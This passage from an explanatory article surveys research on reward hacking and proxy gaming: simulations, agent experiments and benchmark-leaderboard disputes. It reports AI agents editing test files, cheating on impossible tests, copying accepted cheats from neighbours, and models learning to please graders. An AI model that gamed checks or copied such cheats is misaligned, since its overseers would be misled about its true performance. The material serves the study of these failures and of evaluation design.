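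The chatbot row in Laidlaw's table has no entry for training on the true reward because the researchers found that a chatbot could hack the "true" reward model as well, given enough optimisation. The small improvement in that row, from 16.37 to 16.94, therefore needs outside support. They got some by asking another model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the trained chatbot's answers with the original's. It preferred the trained chatbot's answers 52.8% of the time with the chi-squared penalty. With the usual penalty the median was 51.5%, but in one of the five runs it was only 11.9%.

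Exact answers solve the problem only for the few tasks that have them. Khalifa and colleagues gave their models ordinary programming problems to find out whether hacking spread beyond the puzzles. Some programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones because of bugs rather than hacking, so a difference between the two scores no longer proved hacking. The researchers had to use a language model to judge which programs were hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. By its count, the share of hacks among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% after training on the puzzles.

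### Exploits the designer left open

A testbed can measure only the hacking that its designer made possible. In Countdown-Code, every hack involves editing a file in a single step. Comparing the files before and after catches the edit, so it was easy to reduce the reward for passes obtained by hacking. Khalifa and colleagues say their results do not cover exploits spread over many steps or hidden from a monitor.

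The hacking rate also depends on how easy the loophole is compared with the honest task. A model that can't solve a puzzle has more to gain from editing the test than one that finds arithmetic easy. The 96% figure comes from particular small models with this loophole and these examples, so it doesn't predict how often a stronger model will cheat elsewhere.

Reward-model experiments avoid part of this objection because the errors a chatbot exploits arise when the proxy learns from limited data, rather than being planted by the designer. The designer can make these errors larger or smaller by changing the proxy's size or training set. But Gao and colleagues did not think their chatbots could deliberately manipulate a proxy. They warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can, and that more capable systems might change abruptly, as Pan's group had seen in some of its tests.

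A capable model might also game the true reward. In Countdown-Code, that reward is a short program that evaluates the model's expression and checks that it uses the right numbers. If a model found an input that also fooled this program, both rewards would be 1, and the experiment would record the cheat as an honest solution.

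## Simulated populations selected on a score

The systems in the training simulations learned to game a score. Cheating can also become common without any learning if an evaluator repeatedly keeps and copies the highest-scoring systems. Any habit that tends to accompany a high score then spreads, even if nobody wants it to.

### Two rounds of selection

Suppose a company runs 100 coding agents. Half can honestly complete 50 tasks out of 100, and the other half can complete 60. In each half, one agent in five cheats, which adds 15 tasks to its score. The company keeps the 50 agents with the highest scores, makes one exact copy of each, and repeats the process with the new set of 100.

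| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that cheat | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Average score | 58 | 64 | 68 |
| Average true quality | 55 | 58 | 56 |

No agent changed its behaviour. In the first round, the company dropped every weak honest agent, which raised average quality by three tasks and the average score by six. By the second round, the only weak agents left were cheating, and they scored 65, compared with 60 for a strong honest agent. The company therefore kept all the weak agents and dropped 50 of the 60 strong honest ones. Two further rounds would leave only strong agents that cheat, with a score of 75 and a true quality of 60. The average score would then be 17 tasks higher than at the start, but only five of those tasks would reflect better quality.

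Selection also changes which agents cheat. At the start, weak and strong agents are equally likely to cheat, so the correlation between cheating and quality, r, is zero. After one round, r is −0.61, because weak agents survived only if they cheated. A designer who holds r fixed will miss this change.

The geneticist George Price published a general formula for such changes in 1970. *Nature* printed it under the title "Selection and covariance". In the notation of *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), where w is the number of copies an individual leaves and z is any trait, it is:

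average w × change in average z = cov(w, z) + average of (w × change in z during copying)

The first term on the right, selection, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, transmission, covers any difference between a parent and its copy. It is zero here because the company's copies are exact. Each agent the company keeps has a w of 2, each one it drops has a w of 0, and the average is 1. In the first round, the covariance of w with cheating is 0.2, which is the rise from 20% to 40%. The covariance of w with quality is 3 in the first round and −2 in the second.

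Biologists have used the formula to study cooperation, and others have applied it to the selection of music loops. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it to learning algorithms. But the formula only divides up a change that has already happened. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence rather than a law of evolution. To predict the next round, a designer has to specify how the score depends on quality and cheating, and how the number of copies depends on the score.

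Scientific research may work like the company in the example. Successful researchers train more students, who learn their methods. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) describes a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which research groups compete on how much they publish. Less rigorous methods produce more papers, and under most plausible conditions they become dominant, even though nobody in the model changes methods in response to incentives.

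Cheating doesn't always take over completely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models lineages of AI agents, such as the deployed copies of one model, in which every copy faces the same conditions at the same time. A lineage dies out if all its copies do something those conditions don't reward. Suppose only cheating is rewarded in 90% of generations, and only honest work is rewarded in the rest, perhaps because of an occasional thorough audit. A lineage that always cheats has the best odds in any one generation, but it dies out at the first audit. Over the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 90% of the copies cheat and 10% are honest.

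### Competition among people who care about the goal

The simulated researchers in Smaldino and McElreath's model cannot respond to incentives and have no wish to do good work. Braganza added both the ability and the wish. The version with the most detailed results is in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), which first appeared in 2018.

The model has 100 agents, which could be scientists, schools or companies. Each has an amount of effort and a direction in which it applies that effort. The proxy and the goal are also directions, 45 degrees apart. Effort counts towards each in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them:

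proxy value = effort × cos(angle from the proxy)

goal value = effort × cos(45° − angle from the proxy)

| Direction of effort | Proxy value per unit of effort | Goal value per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the proxy (0°) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Halfway (22.5°) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Straight at the goal (45°) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

This is a fairly good proxy, since an agent that aims only at the proxy still produces 71% of the goal value it could have. But an agent that aims at the goal needs 41% more effort than an equally talented rival that aims at the proxy to reach the same proxy value. Because the penalty for effort grows with the square of the effort, its penalty is twice as large.

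Competition, c, is the share of agents that count as losers at each step. With c at 0.9, an agent has to be in the top tenth by proxy value to be safe. Each step has two phases. In the first, the agents take turns to raise or lower their effort, weighing the satisfaction of contributing to the goal, their position relative to the survival threshold, and the burden of the effort. A shortfall from the threshold counts 2.25 times as much as an equal margin above it. In the second phase, each loser has a 10% chance of professional death. A newcomer replaces each agent that dies and inherits the direction of a randomly chosen winner, with a random change of typically about two degrees.

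Braganza ran the model for 100 steps at each level of competition. The agents started in random directions between the proxy and the goal, with an average angle of 22.5 degrees.

With very little competition, agents made little effort, and both values were low. Both rose with competition until its level, c, reached about 0.4. After that, the goal value stopped improving, but the proxy value kept rising until c was about 0.6. At higher levels both fell, because many agents saw no realistic chance of winning and cut their effort. Agents who aimed at the goal gave up most often, even if they were talented.

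Competition therefore helped the goal up to a point, but an official who adjusted it by watching the proxy would have increased it too much. Individual scores would not have helped the official much either, because agents tended to bunch just above the survival threshold, where those with similar scores contributed very different amounts to the goal. Some losers contributed more than many winners.

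Meanwhile, the agents' average direction moved towards the proxy as losers died and winners' successors replaced them, and it moved faster when competition was more intense. In runs of 10,000 steps, however, it stopped short of the proxy, at a similar angle for every level of competition. Once the direction had settled, the best level of competition was only about 0.2. A level that looks right after 100 steps can therefore be about twice the best long-run level.

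The drift stops because the agents care about the goal. An agent whose methods serve the goal gets more satisfaction from each unit of effort, so it works harder, which partly makes up for its lower proxy value per unit. If satisfaction were the only motive, the formulas imply that agents at 22.5 degrees would have the highest proxy values, and selection would keep the average there. The agents' desire to survive favors smaller angles, so the average settles closer to the proxy. When Braganza made the agents care more about the goal, the average settled further from the proxy.

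Braganza also let the agents choose their direction at every step, not just their effort. The final angle was roughly twice as large, so the agents ended up closer to the goal, and they got there almost at once, although one might expect the added freedom to lead to more deliberate gaming. Agents that care about the goal can use that freedom to resist a drift they did not choose. The result depends on their caring about the goal, because agents that cared only about survival would have no reason to turn towards it.

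The figures of 0.4 and 0.2 depend on one set of assumptions and are not advice for a real school system. Nobody has measured the angle between exam marks and knowledge, and the best level of competition falls as that angle widens. At 90 degrees, effort aimed at the proxy adds nothing to the goal, and at wider angles it harms the goal. But across more than 100 additional runs with other settings, the quality of the proxy and the agents' concern for the goal still determined where the population settled, while competition mainly determined how fast it got there.

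### AI models that reproduce by test score

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, sets a correlation between proxy and goal, whereas Braganza's agents had a fixed angle between them. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, meaning its effect on the world, and an alignment signal, meaning how good it looks in a test. Eicher draws the two from bell curves with correlation ρ. A belief with a negative true value and a positive signal counts as deceptive, though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

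The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% when ρ is 0, about 17% when it is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8 and 0% when it is 1. Even a test whose signal correlates strongly with true value would pass many harmful beliefs.

Each test question activates a few of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to reproduce, and the selection pressure, β, controls how much more likely. If one model scores 0.1 higher than another, it is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

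In the basic version, offspring are exact copies. Eicher ran it 50 times at each setting. The final average score was always about 0.4, whatever the correlation. The true value depended almost entirely on the correlation:

| Correlation between signal and true value | Final score | Final true value | Deceptive beliefs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.4 | −0.03 | 35% |
| 1 | about 0.4 | 0.40 | 0% |

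An evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told a useless test from a perfect one. The values also follow from covariance. If signal and value vary equally, selection that raises the signal by 0.4 should raise the value by 0.4ρ, where ρ is their correlation. That is zero in the top row and 0.4 in the bottom row. With no correlation, selection favoured a positive signal regardless of value, and deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% to 35%.

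Changing the selection pressure made little difference to the outcome. Across all settings, the final true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23, and the deceptive share between 19% and 21%. Stronger pressure got the population to its final state sooner, as competition did in Braganza's long runs, but for a different reason. Here, exact copying creates no new beliefs, so selection is limited to the models that existed at the start.

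In a second version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three groups, which were good ones with a strong signal, harmful ones with an equally strong signal, and neutral ones with a weak signal. Selection removes many of the neutral beliefs but cannot distinguish the good ones from the harmful ones. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the harmful group, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Eicher calls this troubling, but the two percentages measure different things. The 32% counts any belief with a negative value and a positive signal, including some from the neutral group, whose average value is barely above zero. Some neutral beliefs already fit that definition before selection began, so selection did not cause all of the apparent rise.

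The third version adds mutation, which randomly replaces some of an offspring's beliefs with new ones, giving selection new material in every generation. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could have a similar effect. At a selection pressure (β) of 15, mutation raised the final score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not rise with it. With mutation, true value fell from −0.06 to −0.08 as selection pressure increased from 1 to 15. That decline is too small to show that stronger selection does harm, since true value varied by as much over the same range without mutation.

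A belief with a poor signal can also survive and spread when a question activates it together with a similar belief that has a strong signal. Geneticists call this linkage. A trait can therefore spread through a population without raising the score itself, so its spread doesn't prove that it is a method of cheating.

### Better tests in the simulation

Eicher then tried two ways to improve the test. One replaced redundant questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs. The other gradually increased the correlation between signal and true value, as if evaluators were learning to judge beliefs more accurately. The table shows the difference each made compared with an unchanged test.

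| Change | Score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated questions | no significant change | −0.060 | – |
| Better judgement | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | no significant change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Updating the questions alone made the true value worse. Eicher suggests the update may disrupt the population before the models adapt. Better judgement reduced deception but also lowered scores, which Eicher considers economically damaging. For an evaluator, though, the lower scores are more accurate, and restoring the old test to raise them would undo the improvement.

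The combination of better judgement, mutation and updated questions did best. Mutation alone had produced the largest rise in scores, and in the combined version it supplied new beliefs that a better test could select from. Eicher did not test the ingredients in pairs, so it is unclear whether the updated questions contributed anything. Simulating better judgement and mutation without them would show whether they did.

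The simulation also makes improvement easy because Eicher raises the correlation directly. A real evaluator has to find out which beliefs are harmful, and would need something like a second measurement. In the simulation, a belief's true value also has no effect on whether a model survives. Real developers may withdraw a model that causes obvious harm, which would remove some deceptive beliefs even if the test missed them.

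### Traits that spread during training

Selection can also take place inside a single AI model, among its possible actions. During reinforcement learning, actions that earn more reward than average become more likely, even if the model doesn't have reward as a goal. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* points out that for some training methods, the equations have the same form as those for competing types in a population, with an action's value in place of a type's payoff.

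In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to explain why some traits become more common during this kind of training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. They tested it on several models and training setups. They aim to identify which pressures favour an unwanted trait, so that developers can change the cause instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards.

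Training might favour reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will accept and does that. *Physics of RL*, which explores the question with a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. Splitting them evenly over ten kinds of task gives each specialised skill 1,000 chances to earn reward, while splitting them over 1,000 kinds gives each skill only ten. Reward-seeking could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way.

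In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Useful general skills, such as careful reasoning, should benefit from variety in the same way. More varied training could therefore raise both true quality and gaming, and a better score would not show which had grown more.

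The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of a model from different points in training that their grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions were more inclined to please the grader than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount and kind of reinforcement learning a model has had, so the rise in one company's model doesn't establish a general rule.

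### Cheating that passes between neighbours

Cheating can spread through a group even if every member survives, because members copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 AI agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task.

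Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. In networks where the honest agents posted no messages, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

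No agent died or left extra copies, so the covariance term in Price's formula was zero. The whole rise came from agents changing what they did, which is transmission in the formula's terms. A simulation in which cheating spreads only through the survival of high scorers would have shown no increase in this case.

Neighbours might cheat for a shared reason, so the contrast between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove copying. In a related experiment, for example, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when they had no earlier work to look at. Vaid found stronger evidence in small teams by controlling what agents saw in a shared record of earlier submissions. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, compared with 96% when it contained one.

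Agents copy a cheat partly because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. In another experiment, agents all saw the same cheat, and 96% copied it when the record marked it as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut this to 68%. But agents can also learn how to cheat from an example that was rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. An evaluator who catches a cheat but leaves it visible may therefore inflate later scores.

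Warnings helped more if they came early. In the networks where honest agents warned that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In the small teams, 20% of agents were cheating after a warning if nobody had labelled the cheat, but 82% were if the record already showed it as accepted.

Models also differ in how often they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and each time reported the faulty test instead of copying. That may not hold for every Anthropic model, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

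Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on another problem later in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. This carryover seems to have depended on what was in the conversation, as expected for models whose weights never changed.

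All the cheating in the large networks occurred on one of the two programming problems. None of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated, although every network had a planted cheater to copy. Vaid counts an agent again in each round, and 3,055 is a third of the total for the networks, which suggests that four of the 12 networks worked on the second problem. Two problems are too few to show which result is more typical, but a simulation that used a single rate of copying for all tasks would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

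## A simulated market of AI companies, evaluators and customers

Benchmark scores influence what AI companies build next, because customers and investors act on them. In an early case described in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 US defence benchmark for speech recognition showed that the best AI did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long decline in interest and funding. In Eicher's simulation, models reproduced according to their test scores, but there were no customers and there was no choice of which skills to improve. Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated a market with both in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

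### How the market works

Six fictional AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers, from software developers who follow leaderboards closely to hospitals that are slow to switch. An evaluator publishes scores, four kinds of funder provide money, a media outlet covers the news, and a regulator can order audits or impose penalties. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

A company's ability consists of six numbers between 0 and 1, one each for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic skill (using tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Each benchmark gives these six abilities weights that add up to 1. Clinical Reasoning, for example, gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning a weight of 0.20. A company's score on a benchmark is the weighted average of its abilities, plus random noise. The market starts with four benchmarks and ends with 13.

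Customers also have weights, which represent their needs. A customer's satisfaction is the average of the company's abilities, using those weights. Satisfaction is the true quality, so the proxy gap is the score minus satisfaction. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues count customers more heavily if their needs resemble what the benchmark measures.

The program keeps the true abilities, benchmark weights and satisfaction out of every simulated actor's instructions. Companies see scores, market shares, news and a rough indication of what their own users value. Decisions for companies, funders and the regulator are made by language models in one version of the simulation and by fixed rules in the other. Customers follow fixed rules in both.

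### A gap without any cheating

No company in this market can copy an answer or tamper with a test. The gap arises because the benchmarks weight skills differently than the customers do.

| Skill | Average weight in the 13 benchmarks | Average customer need at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Communication | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.16 | 0.18 |
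| Safety | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Agentic skill | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On these averages, a company that improves its reasoning by 0.10 raises its score by 0.026 and its customers' satisfaction by 0.018. The same improvement in communication raises the score by only 0.017 but satisfaction by 0.027. A company that follows the scores will therefore work on reasoning, although customers would gain more from better communication. The mismatch changes during a run as more organisations become customers, which raises the average need for safety to about 0.22, well above its weight in the benchmarks.

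Companies can't see a benchmark's weights, but they start with rough estimates and revise them using their scores. Suppose a benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, and a company with 0.4 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning thinks the weights are equal. It expects to score 0.55 but gets 0.505. It lowers its estimates of both weights, reasoning more than knowledge because reasoning contributed more to the mistaken prediction. It then rescales them to add up to 1, which leaves its estimate for knowledge slightly higher than before.

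The company uses these estimates to decide which skills to develop, giving 80% of the weight to what it thinks the benchmarks reward and 20% to what it thinks its customers value. Higher scores attract customers, whose money pays for more development.

Dave and colleagues call the result "emergent gaming" because nobody programmed a company to game anything. But they fixed the 80%, and no company can lower it. The simulation therefore shows that honest companies can produce a gap, as Koretz's maths teachers could by concentrating on the usual topics. It doesn't show how large the gap would be in a real market, where a company could decide to give leaderboards less attention.

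### Making the benchmarks private

Evaluators often keep test questions secret to stop companies from training on them. Dave and colleagues compared a market where all benchmarks were public with one where all were private.

In the simulation, a private benchmark has different weights from a public one. This difference represents the possibility that companies have memorised the public questions or trained for their format, or that the evaluator has picked hidden questions that need a different mix of skills. The evaluator also publishes private scores only every third round.

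Chance has a large effect on this market. In 50 runs with language models, one company's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when it had its first critical safety incident. Dave and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs that started from the same random seed and so had the same early incidents.

When language models made the decisions, private benchmarks shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. They widened it on the other three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning) in all ten pairs of runs.

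The company in the earlier example shows how the gap between score and customer satisfaction can widen. Its knowledge is 0.4 and its reasoning is 0.7, so it scores 0.505 when knowledge has a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the company scores 0.55 with the same abilities, because reasoning, its stronger skill, counts for more. If customer satisfaction is 0.48, the gap grows from 0.025 to 0.07.

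The score of a company with the opposite strengths, 0.7 for knowledge and 0.4 for reasoning, drops from 0.595 to 0.55. If its customers' satisfaction is 0.50, the gap between score and satisfaction shrinks from 0.095 to 0.05, again with no change in ability.

Something like the first case happened on Clinical Reasoning, a test meant to measure medical knowledge. The benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the companies had become better at reasoning. The private version of the test shifted credit from knowledge to reasoning, so their scores rose. Advanced Math mostly tests reasoning, and its private version gave less credit for it, so scores fell closer to satisfaction.

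### Did privacy change what companies built?

To check whether the publication delay or random noise could explain the results, Dave and colleagues ran private benchmarks with the same weights as the public ones. The gap on each benchmark then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, close to what chance would produce. The consistent pattern appeared only when the weights differed.

They also scored the companies' final abilities from each run under both the public and the private weights. This reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. In the runs with fixed rules, it accounted for 93% to 96% of the total change in the gaps. The companies' abilities were almost the same whether the benchmarks were public or private.

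In those runs, privacy changed how the evaluator scored the companies but hardly affected what they built, so the smaller gaps on most benchmarks are not evidence that privacy discouraged anyone from chasing scores. The simulation was still necessary because the companies first had to develop the skills that the benchmarks rewarded. Applying the two sets of weights to their starting abilities gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks.

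The two versions of the simulation agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The exception was Adversarial Robustness, where both changes were tiny. In one version, companies followed fixed rules that could not take into account whether a benchmark was private. In the other, language models made the decisions and often discussed this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was used in the main runs, mentioned private benchmarks or their delayed scores in about a third of its planning notes. This reasoning is unlikely to have caused the result, since the gaps moved in the same direction without it. But both versions calculate scores with the same formula, so their agreement is not evidence that the formula is realistic.

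The formula depends on weights that Dave and colleagues chose by hand, including the weights for the private versions. They did not test whether any real private benchmark moves credit in this way. The gaps also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When the market started with an extra test of specialist knowledge, the gaps on Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules, though the gap on Instruction Following always did.

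The count of ten and three also depends on whose satisfaction the evaluator wants to predict. Four of the 13 results reversed when the comparison included only the customers who care most about safety. The instructions also did not encourage the language models to work out and exploit the private weights, as a real company might. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

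This result shows that a private test can mislead when used as a second measurement. The company that scored 0.595 on the public test and 0.55 on the private one would seem to have an inflated public score, although it had gamed nothing. The comparison of Texas's state test with NAEP had the same weakness. An evaluator can reduce the problem by checking that both sets of questions require the same mix of skills.

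### Publishing only the best score

The evaluator in this market publishes each company's best score to date, so published scores never fall. Dave and colleagues chose this rule to imitate how results appear in public. The rule inflates scores even if the benchmark's weights match the customers' needs perfectly.

Averaging scores cancels out luck, but taking the highest score does not. Among ten equally good entries, the highest score is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations of measurement noise above their average. This expected advantage grows more and more slowly as entries are added, from 0.56 standard deviations with two entries to 2.25 with 50 and 2.51 with 100. Dave and colleagues quote the approximation √(2 ln n), which is much too high for small numbers of entries, giving 2.15 for ten.

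Selecting the top-scoring entry is useful if the entries differ in quality. If those differences are as large as the noise, half of the winner's expected lead is real.

In a small additional experiment, Dave and colleagues let the evaluator sell each company up to ten extra submissions per round and give paying companies early information about new benchmarks. The average gap grew by about 0.01 in both runs with language models. Two runs are too few to establish an effect, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the extra submissions from that of the early information.

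### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard based on votes. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts millions of these votes into ratings.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. Cohere staff began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals.

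According to Dave and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the expected best rating by about 50 points in simulations by Singh's team. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 50-point advantage wins about 57% of contests.

LMArena, the company behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It calculated that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. An 11-point advantage means winning just under 52% of contests.

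Under the formula for the best of many, the two sides' figures imply different standard deviations. An 11-point rise from 50 tests implies about 5 points, whereas a 50-point rise from 20 tests implies about 27. LMArena's reply also gives two ratings of the same model, 1069 and 1054, with a margin of error of 27 points on the first. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 14 points, which is between the other two. The table gives the expected inflation for equally good versions.

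| Versions tested | Noise of 5 points | Noise of 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 22 |
| 27 | 10 | 28 |
| 50 | 11 | 31 |

LMArena's low estimate is therefore reasonable for models with thousands of votes, but the inflation could be two or three times as large for a model whose rating is still uncertain. LMArena pointed out that the ratings of 1069 and 1054 differed by no more than normal statistical error. That answers the complaint that the site rates the same model inconsistently, but not the complaint about selective publication, because a company that publishes only the higher of two such ratings benefits from this error.

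New votes correct the inflation because they are independent of the luck that made one version look best. If the old votes still count, the inflation shrinks gradually. A score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be inflated by about 5.5 points after another 3,000. Counting only votes cast after the model's release would remove the inflation at once, just as Chicago's retests replaced the suspect scores.

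New votes do not help if a company has tuned a model to win votes. Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Voters who liked its style the first time would probably like it again. The rating might be accurate for that version, but it would mislead people about the different version that Meta released to the public.

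Companies can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show that ratings from human voters would rise as much. The result is still good evidence that access to the data helps a company prepare for the kind of questions Arena's users ask.

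Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena has done neither. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release. If Arena lists a model early and the company then releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

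The new rules deal with much of the luck and some of the substitution. They don't give outsiders the number of versions behind a published rating, which outsiders would need to correct a preliminary rating.

### Keeping companies guessing

A company that reports every result can still train for whatever the leaderboard measures. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that an evaluator can counter this by choosing its tasks at random and keeping the full set secret. Three of the researchers also worked on the market simulation.

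An evaluator and a company play a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test tasks, the company decides what to train its model for, and the evaluator then runs the test. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the company may know of others.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever such a set leaves something out, society can get a worse model than it could have had. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret set, the company does best by preparing for every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is.

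This can even encourage work on tasks the evaluator can't test. Suppose customers care equally about coding and medical advice, but the evaluator has only coding tests. Performance on each skill is the square root of the share of training the company gives it.

| What the company expects | Coding | Medical advice | Average for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for certain | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
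| Either, with equal chances | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coding, with a 90% chance | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

In the middle row, the company trains for a medical test that does not exist, and its customers are better off. This benefit depends on which tests the company expects. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most proportional to the difference between the company's expectations and the tasks' real importance. A company that expects only coding tests will train only for coding, even if the tests are secret.

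Each published result also reveals something about the secret set. Suppose the company starts as if it had already seen one coding test and one medical test. If the next eight tests are all on coding, it will estimate a 90% chance that the next one is too, and most of the benefit in the table disappears. In the general model, the maximum loss grows in proportion to m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed and F is the total number that exist. If 400 tasks exist and ten are revealed each month, this fraction reaches 9% after four months and 50% after 40.

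An evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks in each round, but this makes the scores noisier. A leaderboard based on one random task a month would leak very little, but its rankings would be nearly useless.

A better remedy is to find the missing tasks. The evaluator in the example might learn from users' reports of failures, or from a review of the skills covered, that it needs a medical test. The company's growing knowledge of the tests would then do less harm, because the tests would be closer to what customers need.

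Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, of which the evaluator initially knew four. When the evaluator never corrected its tests, the loss to society kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator did correct them, the loss peaked and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

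They also derive the best number of tasks per round, assuming that a unit of variance in the scores is as bad as a unit of lost performance. The best number is three or four if an evaluator replaces a tenth of its test mix each round, there are 400 tasks in total, and scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 0.5. Most evaluators would not accept rankings based on so few tasks. An evaluator that cares more about stable rankings should use more tasks and put more effort into finding gaps.

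Secrecy has a much larger effect on companies in the theory than in the market simulation because the two make different assumptions about how companies respond to it. Truong and colleagues assume that a company broadens its training when it is unsure what the test will contain. In the market runs with fixed rules, companies did not know which benchmarks were private and kept the same method of choosing what to develop, so those runs could not show whether secrecy changes behaviour.

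Real evaluators may also be unable to correct their tests fast enough. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while hundreds of new ones appeared each year. They also warn that private tests are harder for the public to check, so an evaluator that keeps its tests secret from companies may have to ask everyone else to take its scores on trust.

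## Simulated regulators and the reports they audit

Regulators often rely on figures reported by the organisations they oversee. Factories report their emissions and hospitals their waiting times, and officials check only some of these reports because inspections are expensive. Chicago's school system likewise retested only some of its classes. In a simulation, researchers can also see what the uninspected reports left out.

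### Clear rules and firms near the limit

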